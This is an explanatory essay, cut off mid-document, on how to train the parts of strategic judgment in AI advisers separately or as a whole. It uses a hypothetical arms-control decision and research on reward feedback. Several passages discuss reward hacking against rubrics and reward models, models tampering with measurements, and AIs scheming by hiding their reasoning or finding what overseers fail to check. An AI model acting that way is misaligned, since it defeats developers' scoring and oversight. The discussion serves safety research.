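# Decomposing strategic judgment into separately trainable components

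## The parts of strategic judgment and what it takes to train one

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose well among courses of action when stakes are high, other actors respond, and outcomes are slow or unclear. A government weighing a treaty needs it, as does a company considering a new market. A strategic adviser, human or machine, supplies some of this judgment to the decision-maker. The adviser's work has five parts: forecasting what will happen, generating options, modelling the other actors, finding the considerations that would overturn a plan, and clarifying what the decision-maker values.

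The division matters in practice to people who build AI advisers because training works best where answers can be checked, and the five parts differ a good deal in how checkable they are. A developer who trained only the checkable parts might end up with an adviser that forecasts very well but has a poor grasp of what its client wants. That adviser's usefulness would depend on whether strength in one part makes up for weakness in another.

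Companies already use AI to scan markets and summarise competitors' moves, according to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal Strategy Science. The essay's central prediction is that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, which may not be where the reasoning matters most. In an early experiment by Kanis and colleagues that the essay reviews, people working with a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem, but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. A government that consults the same models on arms control gets the same uneven help, with more at stake. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses going much further and leaving nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including strategic decisions, to AI systems.

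### One decision, five questions

A hypothetical government whose companies hold a narrow lead in AI is deciding whether to offer a rival state a mutual cap on the size of AI training runs, with inspections on both sides. A training run is the computation that produces a new model. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, and supporters of a cap hope that very large runs need too many chips to hide.

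Forecasting takes a question with a definite answer and a date, plus any relevant information, and produces a probability. For example, a forecast might estimate how likely the rival is to start a run above the proposed limit within two years. The cabinet mostly needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if the cabinet takes a certain action, such as how likely the rival is to sign if it receives the offer.

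So far the cabinet has two choices, to offer or not to offer. Option generation takes the aim, the situation and the practical limits, and produces more courses of action that differ in important ways. For example, the two states could begin with inspections and no cap, or the government could limit its own companies for six months and extend the limit only if the rival follows.

Strategic judgment also requires modelling other actors, in this case the rival's leaders. The input is an actor's circumstances and what it has said and done. The output is an account of what it wants, what it believes and how it would respond to a given move. The rival's leaders might welcome a cap that works, or they might sign to slow the front-runner down while carrying on in secret. Knowing which is more likely helps forecast whether they will sign, and also helps predict their response to moves that nobody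 has yet asked a forecaster about.

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that would reverse the choice of plan, not just adjust it. The search for one starts from a plan and the case for it. Suppose developers could reach the same capabilities with many smaller runs, or by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. A cap on run size would then leave the danger roughly unchanged, and estimating the probability of a signature, however carefully done, would not reveal this.

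Clarifying values starts from what the decision-maker says it wants and how it reacts to particular cases. It produces a statement of what the decision-maker values for its own sake and how much of one thing it would give up for another. For the cabinet, the statement would include how much of its lead it would trade for a given cut in the risk of a catastrophic accident, and whether it wants the lead itself or only the security the lead is supposed to bring.

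### Where the division comes from

The list derives from decision analysis, a discipline that took shape in the United States in the 1960s. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the term to 1963 and use it for the theory, methods and professional practice that formalise the analysis of important decisions. Ronald Howard worked at Stanford, and Howard Raiffa arrived at the same name independently at Harvard, as Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis*.

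Raiffa taught with decision trees, diagrams that branch at every choice and every chance event, with a probability on each chance branch and a value at the end of each path. In the simplest version the analyst works out the expected value of each option and picks the highest:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here *a* is an option, P(o | a) is the forecast probability of outcome *o* given that option, and V(o) is how much the decision-maker values that outcome. Option generation produces the list of options, forecasting estimates the probabilities, and clarifying values determines V(o) for each outcome. Modelling other actors helps estimate the probabilities when an outcome depends on how someone else responds.

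Some made-up numbers for the cap offer show how the parts interact. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a refused offer −10 and a working cap 100, and the rival has a 30% chance of signing. The offer is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23, so the cabinet should make it. Now suppose a closer reading of the rival's leaders suggests they would cheat undetected in half the cases where they sign, and the cabinet values such a cap at −80. The offer is now worth 0.15 × 100 − 0.15 × 80 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so the cabinet should not make it, even though the 30% forecast of a signature was right.

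Raiffa later wrote that he "completely missed the boat" with his 1968 textbook because he was so taken with the mathematics that he ignored how to identify a problem, specify objectives and generate alternatives. At the RAND Corporation in 1964, he had already seen analysts neglect competing objectives and had found that too often "the hard drove out the soft". Howard and Matheson likewise held that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into formulating the right problem and interpreting the results, and less into computation. Developers who train advisers on whatever has a score similarly risk neglecting the skills that are hard to score.

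In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney, a former doctoral student of Raiffa's, objects that people usually start from the available alternatives and consider their values only when weighing pros and cons. He recommends starting with values. He distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter for what they lead to. An evaluation that includes both counts the same benefit twice. A training cap is a means, and the lead in AI may well be one too. Keeney also cites research in which people facing important decisions listed only about half of their relevant values. The values they missed mattered to them as much as the ones they listed, so an adviser that only asks the cabinet what it wants will get an incomplete answer.

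The five parts come most directly from "decision quality", a checklist that consultants use. In *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024) list six requirements for a good decision: an appropriate frame (the decision's purpose, scope and perspective), creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. In their view, a decision is only as good as the weakest of the six. In one of their cases, an oil company's engineers kept proposing a remote extraction plant with its own refinery, and management kept rejecting the idea. When the board insisted on a fuller set of alternatives, the analysis showed that the most valuable option was extracting the oil and paying others to refine it.

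*The Requirements for Decision Quality*, a book chapter on the same method, groups alternatives, information and values as the "decision basis", which reasoning combines into a choice. The five-part list keeps alternatives and values but splits information into two parts, one of which covers only other actors. One reason for the split is Raiffa's complaint that the boundaries between decision analysis and game theory "should be porous but aren't".

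*CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests AI advisers in a strategy game, also provides some experimental support. The advisers Opus and Sol improved decisions more than Kimi did, although Kimi was better at forecasting by association. Opus and Sol were the best on the panel at inferring beliefs and at predicting which way an action would push events. In one case, Opus corrected the playing agent, which had read a conditional probability of loss as a certainty, and redirected its remaining gold to a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another case, Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences against a threat that never materialised. A comparison of three advisers is weak evidence, but it suggests that skill at extrapolating trends and skill at reading an opponent can differ within the same adviser.

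Finding crucial considerations is not a separate link in the chain; it falls partly under framing and partly under reasoning. The five parts leave out commitment because an adviser cannot supply it. Leaving out reasoning, the step from beliefs and values to a choice, is harder to defend. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) treats that step as a separate skill. The researchers took a model's own probability for an event, computed which action followed from it under the stated payoffs, and trained the model to choose that action. They did not correct the probability, even when it was inaccurate. When payoffs are explicit, this step can be checked mechanically and could be a sixth part. But strategic decisions seldom come with explicit payoffs, and most of the difficulty lies in producing the inputs.

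Other divisions would serve other purposes. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language-model skills, has separate entries for problem framing, evidence appraisal, option generation, selection and action planning. A division is useful for training if developers can score its parts separately.

### How a model learns from scores

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a vast body of writing, and later shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model tends towards whatever earns a high score, and the developers' intentions affect this process only through the scoring.

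The score may come from a mechanical check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known solution; for computer code, it runs a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model using such checks, adding equally weighted rewards for the right answer and the right format. The score can also come from an observed event, as when a forecast is compared with what happened. Both kinds of score are verifiable feedback, meaning they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

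When developers have no such check, they use proxy feedback instead. Often people compare or rate a sample of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings so that it can score far more answers than people could read. Another method uses rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a judge model marks the answer on each one, and a formula combines the marks into one score. The rest of the training is almost the same as when a check exists. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on verifiable rewards as very similar to training on human ratings, except that the reward model becomes optional.

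The two kinds of score differ in how easily a model can exploit them. A program that checks whether tests pass "can't be flattered", in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this stage of training. A reward model only approximates human opinion, and a model trained against it tends to learn to exploit its errors. Researchers call this reward hacking, and DeepSeek's team cited it as a reason for not using any learned reward models in its system's reasoning training. *What Broke & Why* advises making a task verifiable if at all possible, but concedes that this rarely works for open-ended helpfulness. Much strategic advice looks similarly open-ended.

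### Five tests for verifiable feedback

A part of judgment offers verifiable feedback to the extent that it passes five tests: someone observes an outcome; the outcome comes soon enough to train on; the outcome can be credited to this part rather than to luck or another part; there are many independent cases; and a high score requires the skill. The tests overlap with four conditions that *Can AI Do Strategy?* sets for organisations handing decisions to AI: dense feedback, a limited downside, a specifiable goal and clear accountability. Training depends on the feedback and goal conditions, while the other two concern an adviser in use.

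An adviser might predict a 70% chance that the rival will sign if the government makes its offer. That prediction can be scored only if the government makes the offer, because otherwise nobody learns what the rival would have done.

Even when an outcome becomes known, it may come too late to use in training. It could take a decade to learn whether a cap made either state safer, and by then the developers will have replaced the model many times. *Can AI Do Strategy?* contrasts strategy with algorithmic trading, where firms handed decisions to machines fairly quickly once a verified metric showed that the machines did better. Strategy has slower feedback, less clear causes and a less well-defined objective.

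Assigning credit is harder still. Spetzler and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who gets home without an accident, a bad decision with a good outcome. An adviser that reasoned poorly could likewise get the rival to sign because of a lucky change of leadership abroad. If the rival refuses, the adviser may have made a bad forecast, misread the rival's leaders or failed to think of a better offer, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

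Luck averages out only over many cases. An adviser guessing at random on ten yes-or-no questions gets six or more right about 38% of the time, but on 400 questions gets at least 60% right less than once in ten thousand attempts. Raiffa and his colleagues collected many probability judgments from experts, many of them engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time, and no single estimate would have shown this overconfidence. The cases also have to be independent. Four hundred questions about one rival in one crisis may all depend on a single hidden fact, such as whether its leader is ill, in which case they count for little more than one question.

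The last test is whether a model can score well without the skill. This can happen even when answers are checked against events. An adviser that answers "no" whenever asked if a government will do something dramatic will be right most of the time without knowing anything about politics. Proxy feedback makes the problem more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model against rubrics and then had judge models compare it with the original. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria that reward including something, such as completeness, and stronger checking did not prevent the problem when the rubric omitted important failings. A memo on the cap offer could score well the same way, by mentioning inspections, allies, export controls and domestic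 politics, whether or not they mattered to the cabinet's decision.

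## The case for training the parts separately

The most direct way to train a strategic adviser would be to let it advise on real decisions and reward it when they turn out well. People who would rather train the parts separately object first that this provides too little reliable feedback, because important decisions are rare, each yields one result, and that result depends a lot on luck.

### Too few decisions to learn from

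Suppose one adviser recommends the better course 55% of the time and another only 50%. To tell them apart reliably, a tester needs about this many decisions from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.55 and 0.50, *n* is about 1,560. A government that made ten decisions a year as important as the offer of a training cap would need 156 years to judge each adviser, even if it could always tell afterwards whether the advice had been right.

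A large gap takes fewer decisions to detect. An adviser that is right 70% of the time can be distinguished from one that is right 50% of the time after about 90 decisions each. But training mostly improves a model in small steps, and the same noise affects the training algorithm even though it doesn't run a significance test. If it learns from a few dozen results, it will reinforce a lot of bad advice that happened to work.

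Scoring a part directly removes some of the noise. As a crude model, suppose a decision succeeds only if all five parts of the advice are sound, and each part is sound 87% of the time. The adviser then succeeds about half the time, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50. Raising one part to 96% lifts the success rate to 55%. To detect that improvement from the decisions alone, a tester would need nearly 1,500 decisions from each version of the adviser. Scoring only the improved part would reduce that to about 150 cases, because errors in the other four would no longer affect the result. Those cases are also easier to get. A developer can ask a model thousands of small forecasting questions, and many of them resolve within weeks. This advantage depends on the part having its own score, which is much easier to arrange for forecasting than for clarifying values.

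*Can AI Do Strategy?*, by the editors of the Strategy Science special issue, makes a similar complaint about their own field. Strategy research has tried for decades to explain differences in firm performance, which the editors call "a distant and noisy outcome". The paper suggests studying strategists' reasoning more directly, by measuring how broad and novel their options are, whether their analogies hold, whether their causal models are coherent and whether their confidence is well calibrated.

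The editors' prediction that AI will enter strategy where performance is most measurable comes from comparing two ladders. The first ranks strategic questions by the reasoning they demand. At the bottom a firm asks what will happen if a trend continues, then what a familiar action would do, then what would follow from an action that others have tried but it has not. At the top it asks what new way of doing business would make some goal possible. The second ladder ranks how much discretion an organisation gives a machine, from analyst up to chief executive. Firms give a machine more discretion when it has a record of good performance, however it reasons. They can soon check a sales forecast against events, but it may take years to find out whether a new business model works. So the editors see the shortage of benchmarks, simulations and audits as a limit on delegation, separate from any limit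 on what the models can do.

In one study in the issue, Sen and colleagues compared eight language models with people at finding analogies for business problems. People often overlooked valid analogies but rarely misapplied one, while the models rarely missed a valid analogy but often offered spurious ones. A company's profits would not have revealed this weakness in the models, and knowing about it lets a developer work specifically on teaching a model to reject bad analogies.

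Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan goes further in the issue's panel debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*. He argues that AI can do strategy if scholars make strategy verifiable enough to learn, and asks for three kinds of measurement. Prediction tasks would cover events such as product launches and the stock market's reaction to strategic announcements. Experts would compare plans by AI with plans by people. A set of tests would measure what a board would want to know about a chief executive, including appetite for risk and skill at causal reasoning. Csaszar expects language models to be components of a larger system, in which one agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate competitors and customers.

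Of these, only the prediction tasks clearly provide verifiable feedback. The experts' comparisons are proxy feedback and have its weaknesses. A share price is harder to classify, because it is an observed outcome but reflects investors' opinion of a strategy on that day. Csaszar also points to chess and Go, where programs combine a rough evaluation of each position with a search through billions of moves. A chess program's developers can check the evaluation against games won and lost, but strategists mostly can't check theirs against outcomes. A wide search guided by a faulty evaluator will find plans that score well because of its faults.

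### Seeing where the advice went wrong

An adviser built from separate parts would leave a record of its forecast, the options it listed and its account of what the rival's leaders wanted. If the rival refused the cap, a developer could examine each of these and retrain the part that made the mistake.

Ought, an applied machine-learning lab, gives the fullest statement of this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system and supervise only its final results. At the other, the system works through steps that people can understand, and developers supervise those steps. A longer version of the essay, *The spectrum* (2022), points out that people often trust a result because they understand the process that produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its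 modules and the plan for deploying them, without having seen many similar telescopes unfold in space.

Ought's method, factored cognition, breaks a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves, so that people can demonstrate and correct each one. To help someone decide whether to start taking an iron supplement, for example, a system would first make the question precise, then search for studies, check each one for relevance, design and risk of bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. If no studies were left, it would broaden the question and search again. A model can also learn to decide how to break up a task.

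The essay applies the spectrum to an AI that advises businesses. At the outcome end, developers would train it on the returns from its decisions about trades, product launches and hiring. At the process end, it would learn to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. In between, it would imitate human choices but use an opaque predictor of long-term results to pick among options that looked equally good.

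If developers train a system's components together, a component may not represent what its label suggests. Ought's example is MuZero, a system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. It has one network that represents the current state, another that predicts the next state after an action, and a third that estimates value and likely moves. Because the developers optimised all three jointly for reward, the second network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the world. Similarly, if developers tuned an adviser's "rival's intentions" component only to improve final decisions, its output might be useful to the rest of the system but describe the rival poorly.

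Ought also thought that supervising a system's process was safer than training it on outcomes. A system that learns from measured outcomes is rewarded for making the measurements look good, and a capable enough system might do so by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. But the lab conceded that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single metric, and that such training would soon make the components impossible to interpret in isolation. It expected developers to face strong pressure to train end-to-end anyway.

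The 2022 essay relies on argument and example, and reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of adviser. Evidence from elsewhere is only suggestive. Ought was already building Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, on supervised reasoning steps. In mathematics, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a reward model trained on feedback about each step was much more reliable than one trained on final results, but OpenAI did not know how far this would hold beyond mathematics. Steps in strategic reasoning are harder to grade than steps in a proof, which are either valid or invalid, because two experienced diplomats may disagree about a step in the case for the cap.

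Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, later took up the idea. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* says it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model learns from an overseer's judgement of where each step is likely to lead, not from the eventual result. Redwood Research cites MONA as one possible remedy for bad feedback but doubts that purely process-based training would be competitive in many of the situations that matter. It thinks a hybrid might lose less performance.

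Inspection is in tension with the argument from arithmetic. Ought wanted people to judge the steps in advance, which makes the steps inspectable but leaves the developer with proxy feedback. The arithmetic is a reason to score each part against events instead. Ought mentions a compromise by the researcher Eric Drexler, in which AI services have clearly defined roles and each one trains on its own outcomes. An adviser built this way would include a forecaster trained on resolved questions. Its inner workings might be opaque, but people could still see its job and track record.

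### Choosing which skills come first

A developer who trains the parts separately also has some control over the order in which an AI gains skills. This matters most to Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, who ask for a particular capability profile, or pattern of strengths and weaknesses, in their February 2026 essay on deferring to AI systems. They want the AI to be good at messy conceptual work, at anticipating safety problems, and at making strategic decisions under great uncertainty with little feedback. They also want it to make calibrated forecasts, be open to evidence and engage in little motivated reasoning. Their benchmark is top human experts.

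Greenblatt and Stastny want AIs to develop strategic skills early relative to more dangerous ones, such as the ability to reason at length without leaving a readable trace. That ability would help an AI scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its developers would reject. Both sorts of skill tend to grow as models become more capable. If strategic skill lags, the developer has to wait for a more capable model before handing over the work, and that model will be better at hiding things. Improving strategic skill directly lets the developer hand over the work to a weaker model and leaves more time to deal with later risks. Greenblatt and Stastny think the AI need not excel at everything, because strengths can make up for some weaknesses.

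Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that the market alone will produce this profile. Companies can improve their models aggressively on tasks that are easy to check and hope that the gains carry over. The result might be a model that is superb at AI research but mediocre at safety strategy until it becomes extremely capable. Companies also have a reason to avoid some of these skills, because an AI with good judgement and a habit of honesty might tell employees that their employer was being reckless. But Greenblatt and Stastny expect ordinary commercial pressure to produce a reasonable share of the improvement, since many paying customers also want help with tasks that are fairly hard to check.

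Greenblatt and Stastny's training proposals start with tasks that demand difficult judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting and games in which the player has to choose well while still very unsure how the game's world works. Models might also improve by competing against themselves. Where no easy score exists, Greenblatt and Stastny would build training tasks close to the skill they want and pay people to do the scoring. They would also collect human examples and feedback, if necessary from experts recruited at the last minute, and use a lot of computation to get more out of each example.

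Their last proposal is to find out by experiment which tasks improve the skills they want, then train on those tasks at scale. They expect some surprises. Their plan is much less modular than Ought's, because they would target a skill separately but train it through some other task if that worked. They also think substantial transfer is very likely in any AI capable enough for the job.

Greenblatt and Stastny would also like to use forecasting as a test, and training on it would make that test less informative. They imagine giving a model that has never trained on forecasting a very large budget and asking for its best forecasts. A model with good judgement might train a copy of itself to forecast, compare several methods and decide sensibly how much to trust each. If the model had already practised forecasting, a high score would be weaker evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar problem.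 They suggest keeping some kinds of task out of training, at least until the final round.

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt drafted with Thomas Larsen, extends this to skills that are hard to score. A developer could give a model only what people knew in 2005, ask it for ideas about AI strategy, and see which ones make sense in retrospect. It could have a model design a rocket without test flights and then find out whether the rocket works. Or it could ask a model to rediscover research that safety groups never published. In each case the model has to reason without feedback, but people can check the answer later. The hope is that careful reasoning learnt in physics or economics will carry over to AI safety. Judging ideas in retrospect still involves opinion, and the 2005 test works only if the model's training data contains no later knowledge.

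The roadmap also estimates how far the wanted skills may lag. In one estimate, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in general AI research raised to the power 0.6. If AI made general AI research 15 times faster, safety research would go about 5 times faster. The exponent is a guess, based on the view that safety research is more confused and harder to check, though better training could close part of the gap.

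The argument from selection holds only if the developer stops scaling once its model has enough strategic skill, which results in a weaker and safer model. If the developer instead keeps training until a fixed date, the model ends up with the same dangerous skills plus the extra strategic skill.

### A skill that serves any aim

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, revisits a plan that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held around 2013, under which a small team would build a world-altering "Friendly" AI. He thinks the arguments available at the time were enough to show that the plan was bad, and asks why so few people made them. He concludes that humans are terrible at strategic thinking and that AIs may be too, relative to their technological ability. He therefore thinks improving AI's strategic competence might be of paramount importance, but calls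 it a "double-edged blade", even more so than improving AI's competence at philosophy.

Strategic skill helps an AI with bad aims as well as its developers. An AI that can work out where a rival state might hide a forbidden training run can probably also work out what its own overseers fail to check. But to scheme, the AI must also conceal its reasoning and tell a test from a real opportunity, so raising its strategic skill alone should help it only partly. This is less reassuring when the threat comes from people. A company chief or an official planning to seize power could use strategic advice from a perfectly obedient AI, and human oversight of the AI would be little protection if the overseer were the one planning it.

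Dai sees improving human strategic thinking as more reliably good, though he knows of no obvious way to do it. He leans towards pausing or slowing AI development to allow more time. A reply to his post suggests easing the dilemma by building tools that make groups of people better at strategy, instead of an AI that is itself the strategist. People would still choose the aims and make the decisions, and the tools would not need to pursue goals over long periods.

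*Design sketches* (February 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three such tools. The first is a forecaster that people could use like a search engine. Given a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, it would break the question into several precise ones. It would then look up how often similar things have happened, search for other evidence and return probabilities. Its developers could train it on its track record as the outcomes became known.

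The second tool would automate scenario planning. A user would describe a situation and a proposed action. The system would identify the main actors, simulate their choices as if they were players in a role-playing game, and use a "game master" model to generate what followed. After hundreds of runs, it would report the common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference. The cabinet could use it to explore what might follow from offering inspections without a cap. It would be much harder to train than the forecaster, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers could test it on historical cases or compare its output with expert judgement, but a systematic bias in the game master would distort everything that came after.

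The third would automate open-source intelligence, analysis based largely on public information. A user could select any reported statement or action and see the likely incentives behind it, with the evidence for each explanation. Forethought notes that plausible theories are easy to generate, but public information may never show which one is right. It proposes first building a track record in cases where motives are fairly clear and the facts eventually come out, such as companies' behaviour around their earnings reports.

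All three tools could help someone plan to benefit themselves at the world's expense, and if more computation keeps improving foresight, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought still guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them, but calls this a judgement worth revisiting. The reply to Dai therefore answers only part of his worry, because tools keep an AI from acting on its own strategy but don't limit who uses them.

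The sketches show how separately trained parts might support one another. Better forecasts would help the game master judge consequences more accurately. The intelligence tool could turn each theory about an actor into predictions, which could then be checked against events. Forecasting could therefore provide some of the feedback for a part whose own feedback is poor. It could not provide all of it, because the actor might do what the tool predicted for a different reason than the theory gave.

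## The case for training judgment as a whole

The case for training judgment as a whole starts from the fact that its parts depend on one another. For example, an adviser's forecaster can check its account of a rival's leaders only if someone decides which forecasts to make. Supporters of whole training can accept the arithmetic about rare decisions, because their approach doesn't require waiting to see which treaties succeed. A developer could score complete decisions in a simulated world, have experts rate entire memos, or train a more capable general model and expect better advice to follow.

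### How the parts define one another

A cabinet that asks how to keep its lead in AI will want forecasts of the rival's chip supply, an account of the rival's leaders, and options such as a cap or tighter export controls. If it asks how to avoid a catastrophic accident, the adviser has to model the cabinet's own domestic companies, forecast accidents in either country, and consider domestic safety rules as an option. An adviser could answer every question under the first framing well and still be of little help, because nobody asked it the questions from the second.

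The psychologist Gary Klein gave the best-known account of experts who don't work through separate parts. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they rarely compared options. In Klein's model, recognition-primed decision-making, a commander recognises a situation as a familiar type and so knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, a sensible goal and a usual course of action. The commander imagines carrying out that action, and changes or drops it only if the imagined version goes wrong. Klein told of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying what looked like a kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than he expected from such a fire, so he ordered everyone out, though he didn't know why and had no new theory of the fire. The floor then collapsed into a basement that had been burning beneath them.

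Fire commanders, however, see many fires. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Arms control offers little of either. Klein's work therefore supports training judgment as a whole much more strongly where a developer can supply thousands of realistic cases than where only a few exist.

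Experiments on people suggest that splitting a judgment helps in some conditions and does harm in others. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to receive the same problem either whole or in pieces. The results supported splitting, especially for problems people knew little about.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) looked for the limits of this advantage in estimates that people reach by multiplying several smaller ones. They expected splitting to help only when the target was extreme and uncertain. It had improved accuracy on nine such problems in two published studies, but not on six other problems. New experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on 10 problems, showed the same pattern. When the target was not extreme and uncertain, the split estimates were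 often less accurate than direct ones.

Splitting a judgment into parts could make it less accurate, because the errors in the parts combine. An analyst who wants to know how many AI chips a rival has could guess the total, or could multiply the number of data centres by the number of chips in each. Suppose the analyst is typically off by a factor of 2 on each of those numbers, and the two errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale, the squares of the errors add, so the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is off by a factor of 2. With three such numbers, the error grows to a factor of about 3.3. Splitting helps only if the parts are so much easier to judge than the whole that their combined error is smaller than the error of a direct guess.

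People know little about many strategic questions, which favours splitting them. But no formula combines a forecast, a list of options and an account of the rival's leaders into the right decision, whereas the total number of chips is by definition the number of data centres times the average number of chips in each. The experiments also tested how people should answer a question, which may differ from how they should practise, just as a pianist can practise each hand separately but still has to play with both.

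In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure for companies to assess the parts of a decision separately before judging it as a whole. The decision-makers first agree on a handful of assessments that the decision depends on. Analysts then make each assessment independently, so that a good first impression of a takeover target, say, doesn't influence the later ones. The decision-makers discuss the decision as a whole only after all the assessments are in, and they may then use their intuition.

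The idea goes back to Kahneman's work on interviews for the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, and then close their eyes and give an overall rating. The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's earlier free-form interviews had. The overall rating did as well as the sum, so intuition was useful once the interviewers had rated each trait separately.

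Applying the protocol to an AI adviser would mean scoring the parts separately but keeping a final judgment that takes in all of them. But the army could compare its ratings with how recruits turned out, and the cabinet has no comparable record. The protocol also depends on choosing the right assessments at the start. If the cabinet has decided that the question is about its lead, it may never commission an assessment of accidents. That risk is a good reason to train an adviser to revise its questions as it learns more, but a much weaker reason to give up separate scores for the answers.

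### From belief to action

An adviser could also get all five parts right and combine them badly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* is useful here because its experiments isolate the combining step. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft gave six small language models a series of choices between acting and holding back, where acting is right only if some event is going to happen. Acting needlessly costs c_FP, and failing to act when the event does happen costs c_FN. A model that wants to keep its expected cost down should act whenever it thinks the event's probability is at least

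p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In one case, a university student has passed none of nine first-year courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if it estimates the chance of dropping out at 100/1,100 (about 9%) or higher. The simpler version of the cap example has the same threshold, because the penalty is 10 for a refused offer and 100 for a missed cap. A 30% chance of a signature is therefore more than enough to justify an offer.

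The researchers first asked each model for the probability alone, five times, without mentioning any action or stakes, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation, they presented the same evidence with a decision attached and asked for both a probability and an action. Comparing the answers let them distinguish two mistakes that a score for the final choice would lump together. A model might answer 30% when asked only whether the rival will sign, but 5% when the prompt also describes how embarrassing a refusal would be. Declining to make the offer would then be consistent with the 5% estimate, but the stakes would have distorted that estimate. Another model might answer 30% both times and still decline, even though that probability would justify making the offer.

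Both mistakes were common before training. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The larger models did hardly any better. Mentioning payoffs also shifted the models' probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

The researchers then trained the models on example answers that gave the right action for each of those earlier probabilities. In half the training runs, the answers also included the reasoning and the calculation. To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers described each choice in eight ways, such as a bet, insurance, or a sure payment against an uncertain one, and kept some of these framings out of training. They also kept out five of the 20 subject areas, which ranged from medicine to equipment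 failure.

New subject areas caused little trouble. Among the models trained to answer directly, five of the six contradicted themselves at a rate within 3 percentage points of their rate on familiar subjects, and the sixth did better on the new ones. New framings were harder, and if training had included none of the same type, these models still contradicted their own beliefs in 16% to 43% of decisions. Models trained to reason first did very well on familiar framings, and three of them misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. But on entirely new types of framing, three of the six did worse than before training, when they were simply told to reason step by step. The models that answered directly showed the opposite pattern in their stated probabilities. New framings hardly affected these probabilities, but new subjects doubled or tripled their distortion, though from a low level.

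A further test replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the academic support takes to arrange. The right response was to name the missing cost and decline to choose. Untrained models answering directly worked out what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, one model reached 85% and the others at least 93%. But models that had to check for gaps and make the decision in one answer were still wrong on 12% to 27% of the complete problems. Five of the six did best when one specialist looked for gaps and passed complete problems to another that only made decisions. That pair got 88% to 99% of all cases entirely right.

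These results support treating weighing as a sixth part where the payoffs are explicit, and the success of two specialists over one generalist supports training the parts separately. But the trouble with new framings is a reason to train judgment as a whole. A model that meets unfamiliar payoffs has to recognise the choice as a kind it already knows how to make. This is close to what Klein's commanders did, and it is the skill the training taught least well.

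The largest of the six models had only 12 billion parameters, and the researchers cite evidence that frontier models are already fairly coherent. A strong adviser may do the calculation easily, but it would still have to notice which costs the cabinet had left out and ask about them.

### Winning agreement

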